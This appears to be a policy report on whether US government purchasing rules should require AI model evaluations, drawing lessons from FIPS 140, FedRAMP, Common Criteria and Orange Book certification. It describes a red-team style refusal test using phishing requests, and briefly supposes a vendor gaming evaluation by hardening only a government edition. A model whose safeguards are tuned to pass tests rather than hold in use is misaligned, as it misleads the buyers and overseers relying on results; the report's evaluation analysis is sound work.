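# Requiring AI Evaluations in Public Procurement: Lessons from Government Security Certification

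## How a security standard becomes a condition of sale

A certification requirement in public procurement bars government agencies from buying a certain kind of product until an approved body has checked it against a published standard. The United States and Canada have run such a scheme for cryptographic products since 1995. The United States added one for cloud computing services in 2011, and about thirty countries recognize one another's certificates under the Common Criteria, an international security standard for information technology products. Governments now also buy artificial intelligence (AI) models, and some want to require an evaluation of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold before agencies can buy it.

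All of these schemes involve four parties. A vendor makes the product, an evaluator tests it, an authority reviews the evaluator's work and issues a certificate, and a government buyer relies on that certificate. The schemes differ considerably in how much each party decides.

### A rule for buyers that binds sellers

No general law obliges a company to have its encryption tested. The legal duty falls on the agency. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, US agencies must protect their information, and where they do so with cryptography, the cryptographic modules must meet FIPS 140, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, signs it and generates keys. It may be a software library, a chip or a whole device. NIST regards data behind an uncertified module as if it were plain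 text, and puts the rule this way: "if cryptography is required, then it must be validated." ("Validation" is the FIPS 140 word for a certificate.)

An agency that has to encrypt data cannot meet that requirement with an uncertified product, however good the product is. Contracting officers pass the requirement on to bidders, so a vendor must either get the certificate or give up the federal market. Cisco, which makes network equipment, has told its customers that it must meet the standard to sell to federal agencies.

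The condition also affects firms that do not sign government contracts. According to NIST's abstract of FIPS 140-3, the current version, the standard covers modules that contractors operate for an agency as well as those the agency operates itself. A manufacturer may build another firm's certified module into its product and advertise the fact, which gives component makers a reason to seek certificates too. On 30 November 2026 NIST had 181 modules under review, including software from Apple and Alibaba Cloud, solid-state drives from Samsung and a security device for postage meters from Pitney Bowes.

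Canada's Centre for Cyber Security recommends that government departments use modules certified to the same standard, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), whereas US agencies must use them.

A certificate makes a sale possible but does not guarantee it. It shows only conformance to the standard. NIST warns that the scheme does not assess a vendor's ownership, reputation or supply chain, and leaves those questions to the purchasing organization. Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer, had a module under review in November 2026, even though US law has largely kept its surveillance cameras out of federal purchases since 2019.

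### One module's way through FIPS 140

Before 1995, each government office evaluated encryption products itself, and vendors had to support every evaluation separately. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST and the Canadian Centre run together, replaced this with one test that all offices can use. NIST explained in the Federal Register (2019) that it based FIPS 140-3 on ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard that grew out of earlier versions of FIPS 140.

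The standard sets requirements in eleven areas, including interfaces, self-tests and physical security. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, breaks each requirement into items. Each item contains an assertion that must be true of the module, followed by the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must carry out. The standard has four security levels. Level 1 is basic, and software alone can meet it. Level 2 adds evidence of physical tampering, Level 3 adds resistance to tampering, and Level 4 adds protection against environmental attacks such as abnormal voltage or temperature. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* describes Levels 1 and 4 in much the same way.

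The Go Cryptographic Module, a library that supplies encryption to programs written in Google's programming language Go, is an example of the process at Level 1. According to Go's *FIPS 140-3 Compliance*, Google contracts with a small firm, Geomys, to take the module through validation at least once a year, and each time the developers freeze the code and give the frozen copy its own version number.

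As the vendor, Geomys first had to set the boundary, which marks the parts of the product that the evaluation covers. It also had to define the module's modes of operation and supply the documentation. It then chose and hired a laboratory, Lightship Security. Only accredited laboratories, those formally found competent, may do this work.

Part of the testing falls under a separate program for algorithms. The laboratory runs each algorithm on set inputs and compares the outputs with the known correct ones. The standard encryption algorithm AES, for example, has exactly one correct output for a given key and block of data, so a single wrong bit is a failure. The Go documentation lists algorithm certificate A6650 for version 1.0.0 of the module.

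A module's random source needs its own evidence, because an attacker can guess keys that come from a poor one. NIST has issued separate certificates for random sources since 2022. In early 2026, Geomys had finished the algorithm and functional tests for the next version of its module, 1.26.0, but could not submit it until the random source had a certificate. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 March update* (2026) reports that the certificate came in March, after some back and forth with NIST over technical details.

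The rest of the laboratory's work depends more on reading and judgment. Its testers examine the documentation and source code and check each item in the companion standard. If they find a fault, the vendor corrects it and resubmits. NIST warns that a laboratory risks penalties if it sends the CMVP a module with known faults, so most failures presumably happen out of public view, before any report exists. The laboratory then sends the government a finished report with a signed letter recommending approval.

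NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the next steps. NIST collects a fee from the laboratory (the Canadian side charges nothing). Reviewers make a quick first check of the report and may send it back for correction. The module then waits for a full review, after which the reviewers send the laboratory a consolidated set of comments. The laboratory responds, with new tests or documents if necessary, and the exchange continues until the reviewers have no more questions. If the laboratory does not respond for 90 days, the CMVP puts the module on hold, and after 180 days it can drop the module from the queue.

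The sec-certs *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, compiled from daily copies of NIST's public list, records the progress of version 1.0.0 of the Go module. The module was waiting for review by 20 May 2025, and review had begun by 6 December. The laboratory had received the comments by 1 April 2026 and returned its answers to the CMVP by 16 April. The module received its certificate on 27 April.

NIST's *Certificate #5247* is a public web entry that lists the approved algorithms, the laboratory's name, an expiry date of 26 April 2031 and a caveat that there is no assurance of the minimum strength of the keys the module generates. The certificate for version 1.26.0, number 5581 on NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* website, lacks this caveat, probably because that version could draw on the newly certified random source. A buyer who checked only that a certificate existed would have missed the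 difference.

The certificate covers one version. If the vendor changes the product without having it revalidated, the certificate no longer applies to the changed product, though lighter procedures exist for small changes. Version 1.26.0 therefore needed its own review, which it entered five days before its predecessor's certificate appeared. That review finished in November 2026.

A certificate normally moves to a historical list after five years, or earlier if, for instance, NIST withdraws approval from an algorithm that the module uses. An agency may keep using a historical module if it judges the risk acceptable. The CMVP can also revoke a certificate if it discovers false information in the application or a serious security flaw, and nobody may then cite that certificate as proof of compliance.

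The buying agency still has to confirm that the version on offer is the one on the certificate, and NIST advises it to ask the vendor for a signed letter with the certificate number. In sales material, "FIPS 140-3 compliant" means only that the vendor believes its product meets the standard. This is self-attestation, which involves no outside check. "FIPS 140-3 Inside" means that the product contains a certified module, with no assurance that the product uses the module correctly.

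### One cloud service's way through FedRAMP

A cloud service is harder to assess than a software library because it runs on the vendor's own computers, its developers change it constantly, and its security depends on staff and procedures as much as on code. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses such services once so that many agencies can use the result. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announces that the program will take no new applications on its traditional path after 11 June 2027. The successor, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the paperwork with automated evidence. Later sections still draw mostly on experience from the traditional path, which FedRAMP continues to document in full.

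A company that sells case-management software over the web and wants federal customers first needs an agency willing to be the initial authorizing agency, usually called the sponsor. The sponsor agrees to review the security evidence and decide whether to use the service. It takes on no risk for the rest of the government, but it is the first to review the evidence and has to spend extra time if that evidence is poor.

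The company and the agency then settle which control baseline applies. A control is a single security requirement, such as a second factor at login or a deadline for installing patches, and a baseline is the set of controls required for a given level of potential harm. FedRAMP long used three baselines, Low, Moderate and High, with a few hundred controls at the Moderate level. The 2026 rules rename them Classes B, C and D and add an entry level, Class A (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026).

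The company writes a system security plan, a long document that describes the service's boundary, how data flows through it and how the company meets each control. The company also hires a third-party assessment organization, an independent firm that FedRAMP recognizes. The assessor writes a test plan, tests the service and reports every risk it finds, with a recommendation. The developers must freeze the service during the tests.

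A company can still get authorization with unresolved weaknesses. It answers the assessor's report with a plan of action and milestones, which lists the weaknesses and the dates by which the company will deal with them. An authorizing official at the agency weighs the remaining risk and signs an authority to operate if that risk is acceptable for the agency's purposes. This decision differs from FIPS 140 certification, in which the CMVP determines whether a module conforms to the standard.

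FedRAMP then gives the file what it calls a "cursory review" to check that it is complete and that other agencies can reuse it, and lists the service on a public marketplace. Each additional agency reads the same file and signs its own authority to operate. FedRAMP now calls its own decision a certification because the older term, authorization, was easy to confuse with the agency's decision. To keep later agencies from starting over, FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of the new rules, forbids them to add their own security requirements unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need.

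FedRAMP has no equivalent of the five-year expiry date and instead requires what it calls continuous monitoring. Every month, the provider sends its agency customers vulnerability scans, incident reports and an updated list of weaknesses. It also asks for approval of significant changes and pays for an independent assessment every year. Each agency has to review the material for itself, although a provider with several agency customers must offer them a common forum for doing so.

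### The Common Criteria, and the schemes side by side

The Common Criteria standard covers products as different as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards, so it has no single list of requirements. The vendor writes a security target, a document that defines the product's boundary and claimed security functions. For many product types, the claims must follow a protection profile, a template of requirements that governments and industry have agreed on. A licensed laboratory tests the product against the claims, and a national body, such as the National Information Assurance Partnership in the United States, reviews the work and issues the certificate. Some certificates carry an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7, which reflects the depth of the examination. The level is a poor guide to the product's security because a thorough evaluation of narrow claims can earn a high one. Countries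 in the Common Criteria's recognition arrangement accept one another's certificates up to a limited depth of evaluation. US policy requires products of this kind to be evaluated if they are used in national security systems.

| | FIPS 140 | FedRAMP (traditional path) | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object certified | One version of a cryptographic module | A cloud service in operation | One version of an IT product, against stated claims |
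| Tester | Accredited laboratory | Third-party assessment organization | Licensed laboratory |
| Payer | Vendor | Vendor; agencies bear their own review costs | Usually the vendor |
| Final decision-maker | CMVP | Each agency for its own use; FedRAMP for the marketplace listing | National certification body |
| Period of validity | Normally five years | No fixed term; depends on monthly reports and a yearly assessment | Normally five years |

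In all three schemes, the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator. This keeps most of the cost off the public budget, and it means the evaluator works for a client with an interest in the result.

### What testing an AI model involves

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Suppose an agency wants an assistant for its staff and needs to know whether the model will help someone write phishing emails, messages that trick the reader into giving up a password. An evaluator writes 300 requests for such help, some direct and others presented as security training or a scene in a novel, then sends each one to the model and saves the reply. A grader, either a person or a second AI model with written instructions, decides whether each reply would be of real use to a fraudster. If 12 of the 300 would, the failure rate is 4 percent.

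A test of whether a model refuses harmful requests resembles a FIPS 140 test in having set inputs and recorded outputs, but it has no exact correct output to compare them with. A model can refuse in many acceptable ways. It can also decline in its first sentence and then list what makes a phishing email convincing, and two careful graders might score that reply differently. A purchasing rule would therefore have to specify the grading instructions as well as the requests, and perhaps the grader too. Only the algorithm tests in FIPS 140 have an answer key, and laboratories and reviewers argue over much of the rest. Still, those tests give FIPS 140 a minimum standard that can be checked exactly, which no evaluation of a model's behavior has.

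Results also vary between runs. A language model usually picks each word partly by chance, so the same request may be refused once and produce a usable email the next time. The 300 requests are also a small sample of what users might type. If they behave like a random sample, 12 failures in 300 are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate between about 2 and 7 percent. Under a rule that allowed at most 5 percent, the agency could not tell whether the model had passed. The evaluator would need about 1,500 requests to narrow the margin to one percentage point either way. An AES test does not need this allowance because a correct implementation gives the same answer every time.

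AI systems also change more often than validated cryptographic modules. Geomys took two frozen versions of its module through the CMVP in the eighteen months to November 2026. AI developers often release new models within months of the last, and between releases they adjust the filters around a model and the standing instructions it receives with every request. Editing those instructions can change how the model answers the 300 phishing requests, even if the model itself stays the same. Under the FIPS 140 rule, an edit inside the boundary would void the certificate until the vendor had it revalidated. Under traditional FedRAMP, someone would first have to decide whether the edit was significant, and if it was, the vendor would ask its agency customers to approve it.

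## What public buyers of AI require now, and the case for requiring more

US agencies buy AI models under rules that call for documents and, where practicable, tests, but not a certificate. As of December 2026, the main federal purchasing rules set no minimum score and do not require testing by an outside laboratory. Each agency decides for itself whether the evidence is sufficient.

For most purchases, the rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for the executive branch, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through. A presidential memorandum covers national security buyers. A separate executive order lets developers submit a model for government assessment before release, whether or not they want to sell it to an agency.

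### Documents from the vendor

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy large language models, the kind of AI that generates text, only if they follow two "Unbiased AI Principles." The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to give accurate and objective answers and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

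OMB's director, Russell Vought, turned the order into purchasing instructions in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Every solicitation for a language model after 11 December 2025 must include terms on the principles. The agency must also ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a channel through which users can report bad outputs. A card is a developer's own summary of its product, often covering the training process, the known risks and the model's scores on standard tests. Large developers already write most of this material for other customers, so the request probably adds little work.

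An agency can ask for more, as it might for a chatbot that will answer questions from the public. The vendor may then have to explain what it did in training to make answers factual, what its filters block, and whether it changed the model to satisfy a foreign regulator. The agency can also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. In one common test, the tester sends the model pairs of requests that differ only in their politics, such as requests to assess the record of a senator from each party, and compares the replies.

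All of this evidence comes from the vendor. Vought did not tell agencies to rerun the bias tests or compare the scores with a threshold, so the arrangement is closer to self-attestation than to FIPS 140. It still has legal force. Under the memorandum, agencies should make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, which lets them terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. But the memorandum does not define how much slant in a model's answers counts as a violation.

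Many agencies get their models through resellers or as part of a larger software product, and these sellers know only what the developer chooses to tell them. Vought told agencies to allow for this and advised them against demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### Tests by the agency

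Testing falls under an earlier memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). It applies to solicitations issued since 30 September 2025. It does not cover national security systems, the intelligence agencies, or common commercial products in which AI is one feature among many, such as word processors.

When agencies compare offers, they must test the proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable." Their contracts must also let them evaluate the system regularly after the award, for example every three or six months. For these evaluations, the agency must use data it chooses itself, which should resemble what the system will meet in use and be unavailable to the vendor. This makes the evaluation a held-out test. In the phishing example, the agency would write the 300 requests itself and keep them secret. A FIPS 140 vendor,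 by contrast, can read every assertion in the standard before applying.

The agency may instead let the vendor do the testing, but it must then oversee the work closely and ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. This gives up much of the benefit of a held-out test, since a vendor can hardly run a test without seeing the questions.

M-25-22 requires the contract to describe the vendor's own testing procedures, but it does not require any particular test. OMB also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before it replaces the old one. An agency could therefore write a pass mark into its contract, for example that the model may give usable help with no more than 5 percent of phishing requests. Another agency buying the same model could choose 2 percent, or set no limit.

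The word "practicable" gives agencies a lot of discretion. OMB set no minimum amount of testing, and an agency without staff who can design a test might reasonably conclude that testing is not practicable. Agencies that do test will often repeat one another's work, much as government offices did with encryption products before 1995. OMB tried to limit this duplication by having GSA build a repository of shared tools and contract language, and by barring contract terms that stop an agency from disclosing a vendor's test results internally.

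The rules are stricter for what OMB calls high-impact uses, in which the model's output is the main basis for a decision with serious effects, such as who receives a government benefit. Contracts for these uses must ensure compliance with a set of minimum risk practices. The vendor must also describe the system in enough detail for the agency to complete an impact assessment.

One existing check can block an agency from using an AI system. Any AI system that runs on an agency's behalf needs an authorization to operate, the same signed decision that FedRAMP supports for cloud services. That decision covers information security, so an AI service could receive one even if its model would write phishing emails for anyone who asked.

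Agencies can expect some help with evaluation methods. In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, signed an agreement with GSA. It covers USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI and GSA will write guidelines for assessments before deployment and build tools for measuring performance afterward. NIST did not announce a minimum result that models on the platform must achieve.

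### The GSA contract clause

GSA has gone further than OMB in reserving the government's right to test. It published a draft clause on 6 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), and presented it as a way to carry out M-25-22. After two rounds of comments, GSA issued the final text in late September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing regulation that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October and remains in force until GSA withdraws it or completes the rulemaking. Under GSA's general instructions for such changes, contracting officers decide whether to add the new text to existing contracts.

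The clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an AI agent or a document tool in which a language model is a material feature, and government data passes through the product. It does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI. Wiley Rein reports in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause overrides a vendor's terms of service where the two conflict.

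*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the policy's main provisions. The government may run automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government." The vendor must make "reasonable efforts" to ensure the model is accurate and objective, but does not have to guarantee that it is. On request, the vendor must also provide documentation and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles.

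Under the final text, the government may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor dealt with its performance problems. A vendor can now lose the business even if its model passes testing. GSA did, however, cap the vendor's share of decommissioning costs at 25 percent of an order if the government terminates that order for cause.

The vendor has seven calendar days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades the model's performance or truthfulness. The vendor has to test for these effects to know when to report, but no test requirement appears in the published accounts of the clause. For example, a company that edits a chatbot's standing instructions would need to run something like the 300 phishing requests before and after the edit to know whether it had weakened the safeguards.

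### National security buyers

The White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), dated 5 June and known as NSPM-11, requires the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to assure that every AI system they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. A robust system keeps up that performance in other conditions, including ones its designers did not intend. People can direct a steerable system's behavior toward chosen objectives, and they can monitor and correct a controllable system. The memorandum sets no measure for any of these properties.

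It does require testing, evaluation, validation and verification, but does not specify who must do this. The Secretary of Defense, acting through the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard methods to the White House for review. Those methods could contain thresholds, and some may stay classified.

NSPM-11 restricts changes to AI systems more tightly than the GSA clause does. Buyers must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade a system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor that wanted to tighten a filter might have to get approval first, whereas GSA requires only notice, and only when the change makes the model worse. The White House also wants national security staff to have the most advanced models "without delay."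 A review that took about a year, as the Go module's did, would be hard to reconcile with that instruction.

### Assessment before release

Executive Order 14409, which the president signed on 2 June 2026, has agencies assess whether a model is powerful enough at hacking to threaten national security, whereas the purchasing rules concern whether it suits a government office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government uses classified tests to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model," and a developer can volunteer such a model for examination for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

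Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The government finished the detailed framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reported that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and only if they combine state-of-the-art capabilities with national security risks. Neither term has a clear definition. During the review, the government has to keep the models in high-security environments, limit staff access and log that access in detail.

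The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says assessments under the order may build on CAISI's earlier work. CAISI already tests models before release under voluntary agreements, and the government signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Congressional Research Service says the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for publishing the results. An agency choosing between models may therefore never learn how they performed in these tests.

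Some observers doubt that the review is voluntary in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system. TechTarget (2026) raises the doubt particularly for vendors that work with federal agencies or bid for their contracts. Formally, an agency may still buy a model whose developer declined the review.

| Rule | Documents from the vendor | Tests the vendor must run | Tests by the government | Pass mark needed to sell |
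|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-22 | Description of its testing procedures; more for high-impact uses | None by name; the agency may delegate its own tests | Required where practicable before award; regular evaluation allowed afterward | None, though an agency may set its own |
| OMB M-26-04 | Four items; evaluation results if the agency wants them | None | Not addressed | None |
| GSA clause | Documentation and testing methods on request | None reported, but notice of harmful changes presupposes some | Automated assessments | None reported; suspension possible at any time |
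| NSPM-11 | Not specified | Not specified | Testing required, tester not named | None in the published text |
| Executive Order 14409 | Access to the model, if the developer volunteers | None reported | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None; separate from purchasing |

### The case for a purchase condition

A purchase condition would add a requirement that a model reach a minimum result on a defined evaluation before any agency could buy it. One attraction is that the government already decides what it buys. The president has ruled out licensing under Executive Order 14409, and a general duty to test models before release would need a law. The Congressional Research Service lists bills that would create such a duty and suggests that Congress consider whether voluntary review is enough. The administration has already used contracts to pursue its aims for AI. It relies on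 them to enforce the unbiased AI principles, and in NSPM-11 it names contract clauses as a way to stop vendors from switching systems off.

This argument is stronger for an agency's own contracts than for a rule one agency writes for all the others. Palantir, which sells data and AI platforms to the government, told GSA that the agency had no independent authority to issue a governmentwide rule and should withdraw its AI clause, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

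Making evaluation a condition of sale would also create customers for evaluators. The FIPS 140 requirement supports accredited laboratories, which vendors such as Geomys pay. AI evaluation for the government has no comparable source of income. Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for developing the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should accept high-stakes AI outputs on the basis of verifiable evidence rather than institutional faith. If vendors had to pay for an evaluation before they could sell, producing that evidence would no longer depend on an agency's spare budget.

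The government would also gain leverage over developers. The Congressional Research Service warns that voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline it, and a developer that might lose federal sales has a reason to accept. The effect could spread through other companies' products, as it did with FIPS 140, because software firms that sell to agencies would want certified models in those products. The public would benefit too if developers sold everyone the same model with the same safeguards, but a vendor could put stricter filters on a government edition, have that edition evaluated and leave the public one unchanged.

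The most practical argument for a common evaluation is that M-25-22 already obliges agencies to test the AI they buy where they can. If all agencies accepted a single evaluation, small agencies would not have to design their own, and vendors would not have to support dozens. Agencies would not each have to test whether a model helps fraudsters, but they would still need to test it on their own tasks, because a general evaluation cannot show how well the model summarizes a veteran's medical file.

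### The case against

A purchase condition applies only to developers that want to sell to the government, so it would not cover a model built for other customers, however dangerous. Will reports that some companies that sell to agencies have warned that they may look for federal work outside GSA's contracts. A condition that covered every agency would close that route, and vendors would have to comply or give up the federal market.

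Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fit the arrangement poorly. Nvidia objected that GSA's June draft would in effect exclude these models, because it put duties on publishers that have no relationship with the government and never see its data. Palantir objected that a platform company cannot answer for the behavior of a model someone else made. GSA's final clause partly addresses Nvidia's complaint by giving a subcontractor obligations only if it handles government data.

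That solution works for data protection but not for evaluating behavior, because a model's behavior depends on how its developer trained it, no matter who holds the data. The company selling the model to the agency would probably have to commission the evaluation. It wouldn't need the developer's permission, because it can download the weights and test a fixed copy.

Industry groups also object to the compliance burden. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, asked GSA to phase the clause in and to reduce burdens that it expected to fall unevenly (PSC, 2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warned of a "chilling effect" on contractors' use of AI. Even after GSA revised the clause, Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation saw several provisions that could keep technology companies out of the public market (Will, 2026).

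These forecasts come from groups whose members would bear the cost, and they concern a clause that deals largely with data handling, so they give little idea of what an evaluation requirement would cost. A concern about competition is more relevant. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers worry the review under Executive Order 14409 will entrench the large companies' closed models as "government-approved." A certificate would be a much more explicit form of approval than a review with unpublished results.

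Civil liberties groups fear that officials will use evaluations to punish views they dislike, and the existing rules support this objection more than any other. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing models for bias. But she told Will that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people, and that rejecting a model for it might amount to rejecting opinions. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause still left some room for such pressure, but less than the drafts had. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, took GSA's cuts as a sign that the unbiased AI requirement was technically and contractually unworkable.

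Whoever writes the grading instructions for a test of political neutrality decides what counts as neutral, whereas an official who disliked a vendor could not mark a correct AES output wrong. Even without a neutrality test, officials have wide discretion, since the GSA clause lets them suspend a model at any time. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) recounts that the government broke with Anthropic in early 2026 over its terms of use, not a test result, shortly before GSA published the first draft of the clause.

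A purchase condition could narrow that discretion if officials had to publish the grading criteria in advance and apply them to every vendor. They could still keep the test questions secret. If the criteria were secret too, like the framework under Executive Order 14409, the condition would do more harm than the present rules, because one unfair result could shut a vendor out of every agency.

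## Defining what is evaluated, and what happens when it changes

A rule that lets agencies buy only evaluated AI products must specify the product's boundary, the version and settings the certificate covers, and what the vendor has to do after changing something inside the boundary. A narrow boundary can leave out the part that fails, as happened with Windows NT and a group of encrypted USB drives. There is also a risk that a strict boundary will turn every repair into a compliance problem, which has been the usual complaint about FIPS 140.

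### What a FIPS 140 certificate covers

NIST lists the module's version, its vendor and the operating environments the laboratory tested it in on each certificate. An operating environment is the operating system and the hardware it runs on. This tested combination is the benchmark for a buyer's own installation. A vendor may put several versions on one certificate only if they have the same cryptography, self-tests, user roles and security levels, among other things.

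Many customers run something slightly different from what was tested. NIST therefore allows a vendor or customer to move a Level 1 software module to another compatible operating system and declare that it still works there, as long as nobody changes the source code. The module keeps its certified status, but NIST does not vouch for its correct operation or the strength of its keys in the new environment. Key strength can change because a module may draw its random numbers from the machine it runs on. Modules certified for physical security at Level 2 or higher cannot move this way, since a laboratory would have to test the new hardware.

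The boundary usually excludes other software on the machine, including the application that calls the module and, often, the program that asks the user for a password.

### Windows NT and the USB drives

In the 1980s and 1990s, the US government rated operating systems under a standard called the Orange Book. A system with a C2 rating was supposed to keep users out of files they weren't authorized to see and record their attempts. A 1987 policy required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems. Lipner (2015) writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that most vendors complied, so government customers found it hard to buy a commercial operating system that had not gone through a C2 evaluation.

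The National Security Agency (NSA) gave Microsoft's Windows NT the rating on 31 July 1995. Lee and Schell (1996), in *Network Security*, quote the government's list of evaluated products, which classed NT as a standalone workstation because the evaluated configuration did not include a network. Lee and Schell, who were writing for Microsoft's competitor Novell, concluded that a customer who installed a network card no longer had the configuration the NSA had rated.

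The Defense Information Systems Agency planned to put NT on every system in a network of 6,500 nodes. Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) reports that the NSA had evaluated NT on two Compaq computers with disabled floppy drives. On an ordinary PC, an intruder could start the machine from a floppy disk and read, copy or delete protected files without NT running. A consultant demonstrated this to dozens of people at a conference that spring. In June, a contractor for the defense agency reported that, because of this weakness, NT could not provide the protections C2 required.

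Microsoft answered that administrators had to restrict access to the power switch, the floppy drive and the computer case. The defense agency's chief information officer had approved the installation and said she did not know of the contractor's conclusions. She explained that she relied on the NSA, which had just certified NT.

Neither account reports a break-in on that network, so the case shows a mismatch between the rating and the use, with no known damage. An attentive buyer could have spotted the mismatch, because Microsoft told customers in *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* that certification applies to a particular installation, including its hardware and surroundings, and never to an operating system alone. In December 1999, more than four years after the first rating, a later version, NT 4.0, completed a C2 evaluation that did include networked use, according to Microsoft's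 *Windows NT C2 Evaluations*.

The boundary for the USB drives covered only part of a product that customers bought as a whole. Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) reports that the German security firm SySS found a way to read the encrypted drives without knowing the password or breaking the AES encryption. A program on the user's computer checked the password and, if it was right, sent the drive a string of characters that unlocked it. The string was always the same, and SySS wrote a tool that made the program send it regardless of what the user typed.

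At least three of the affected USB drive models, from SanDisk and Verbatim, had FIPS 140-2 certificates. NIST initially concluded that the fault was in the software that authorized decryption, which was outside the module it had certified. It had not revoked any of the certificates at the time of the report. Kingston recalled its affected drives, while SanDisk and Verbatim issued new software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure*.

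NIST's reading is debatable, because the drive itself accepted an unlock command that never varied. Even if NIST was right, the customer had bought a drive that a thief was not supposed to be able to read, and the certificate did not cover everything that protected it. Schneier, in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, thought the problem was that hardly anyone understands what the certificate means, so people assume a certified device is secure.

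### Certified code and running code

Security specialist Ryan Hurst has combined the public FIPS 140-3 validation records into a dataset that anyone can query. In Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, he finds that many current modules depend on software outside their boundaries, such as the bootloader that starts a device. In some products, the bootloader also checks that the firmware is genuine before running it.

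One record lists the bootloader only as "CNN35XX-UBOOT-4.03-03." A buyer can tell from this that the vendor adapted U-Boot, a common open-source bootloader, but not which version it started from or whether it added later security fixes. The security firm Binarly recently found flaws in the part of U-Boot that reads a firmware file and verifies its signature. The errors were in the ordinary code around the signature mathematics, which was sound. Hurst, who discloses that he advises Binarly, suggests that buyers use the records to ask vendors specific questions, such as whether anyone has analyzed the released code for these flaws.

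His best-known figure, from Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, is that 324 of 415 modules (78 percent) showed no recorded public update after their first validation. He takes this as a sign that certified code stays unchanged while researchers, increasingly with the help of AI, keep finding bugs in similar code.

Hurst counted changes to certificate records and did not examine what customers run, so the figure does not quite show that. A vendor may have patched its module and shipped the new version without a certificate, or obtained a new certificate for it, as Geomys did with the Go module. Some of the modules may also be too recent to have needed an update. The figure does suggest that a customer who insists on the exact version listed on a certificate will usually get the code the laboratory first tested, without any later fixes.

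### Which changes need a new review

In its 2025 manual, NIST defines twelve kinds of submission for FIPS 140-3 modules, from correcting the vendor's contact details to a full validation. All go through an accredited laboratory. Several require regression tests, which check that existing functions still work after a change.

| Change to the module | Laboratory's work | Effect on the certificate |
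|---|---|---|
| Code change that does not affect security requirements | Confirms this and tests the requirements the change touches | Updated, with the same expiry date |
| New operating environment | Retests the algorithms there and runs all regression tests | Updated, with the same expiry date |
| Fix for a published vulnerability that affects security requirements | Confirms that nothing else changed, tests the affected requirements and runs some regression tests | Updated, with the same expiry date; the old version normally comes off |
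| Security changes below 30 percent | Tests the affected requirements, runs all regression tests and applies the latest guidance | New certificate, normally for five years |
| Larger changes | Full validation | New certificate, normally for five years |

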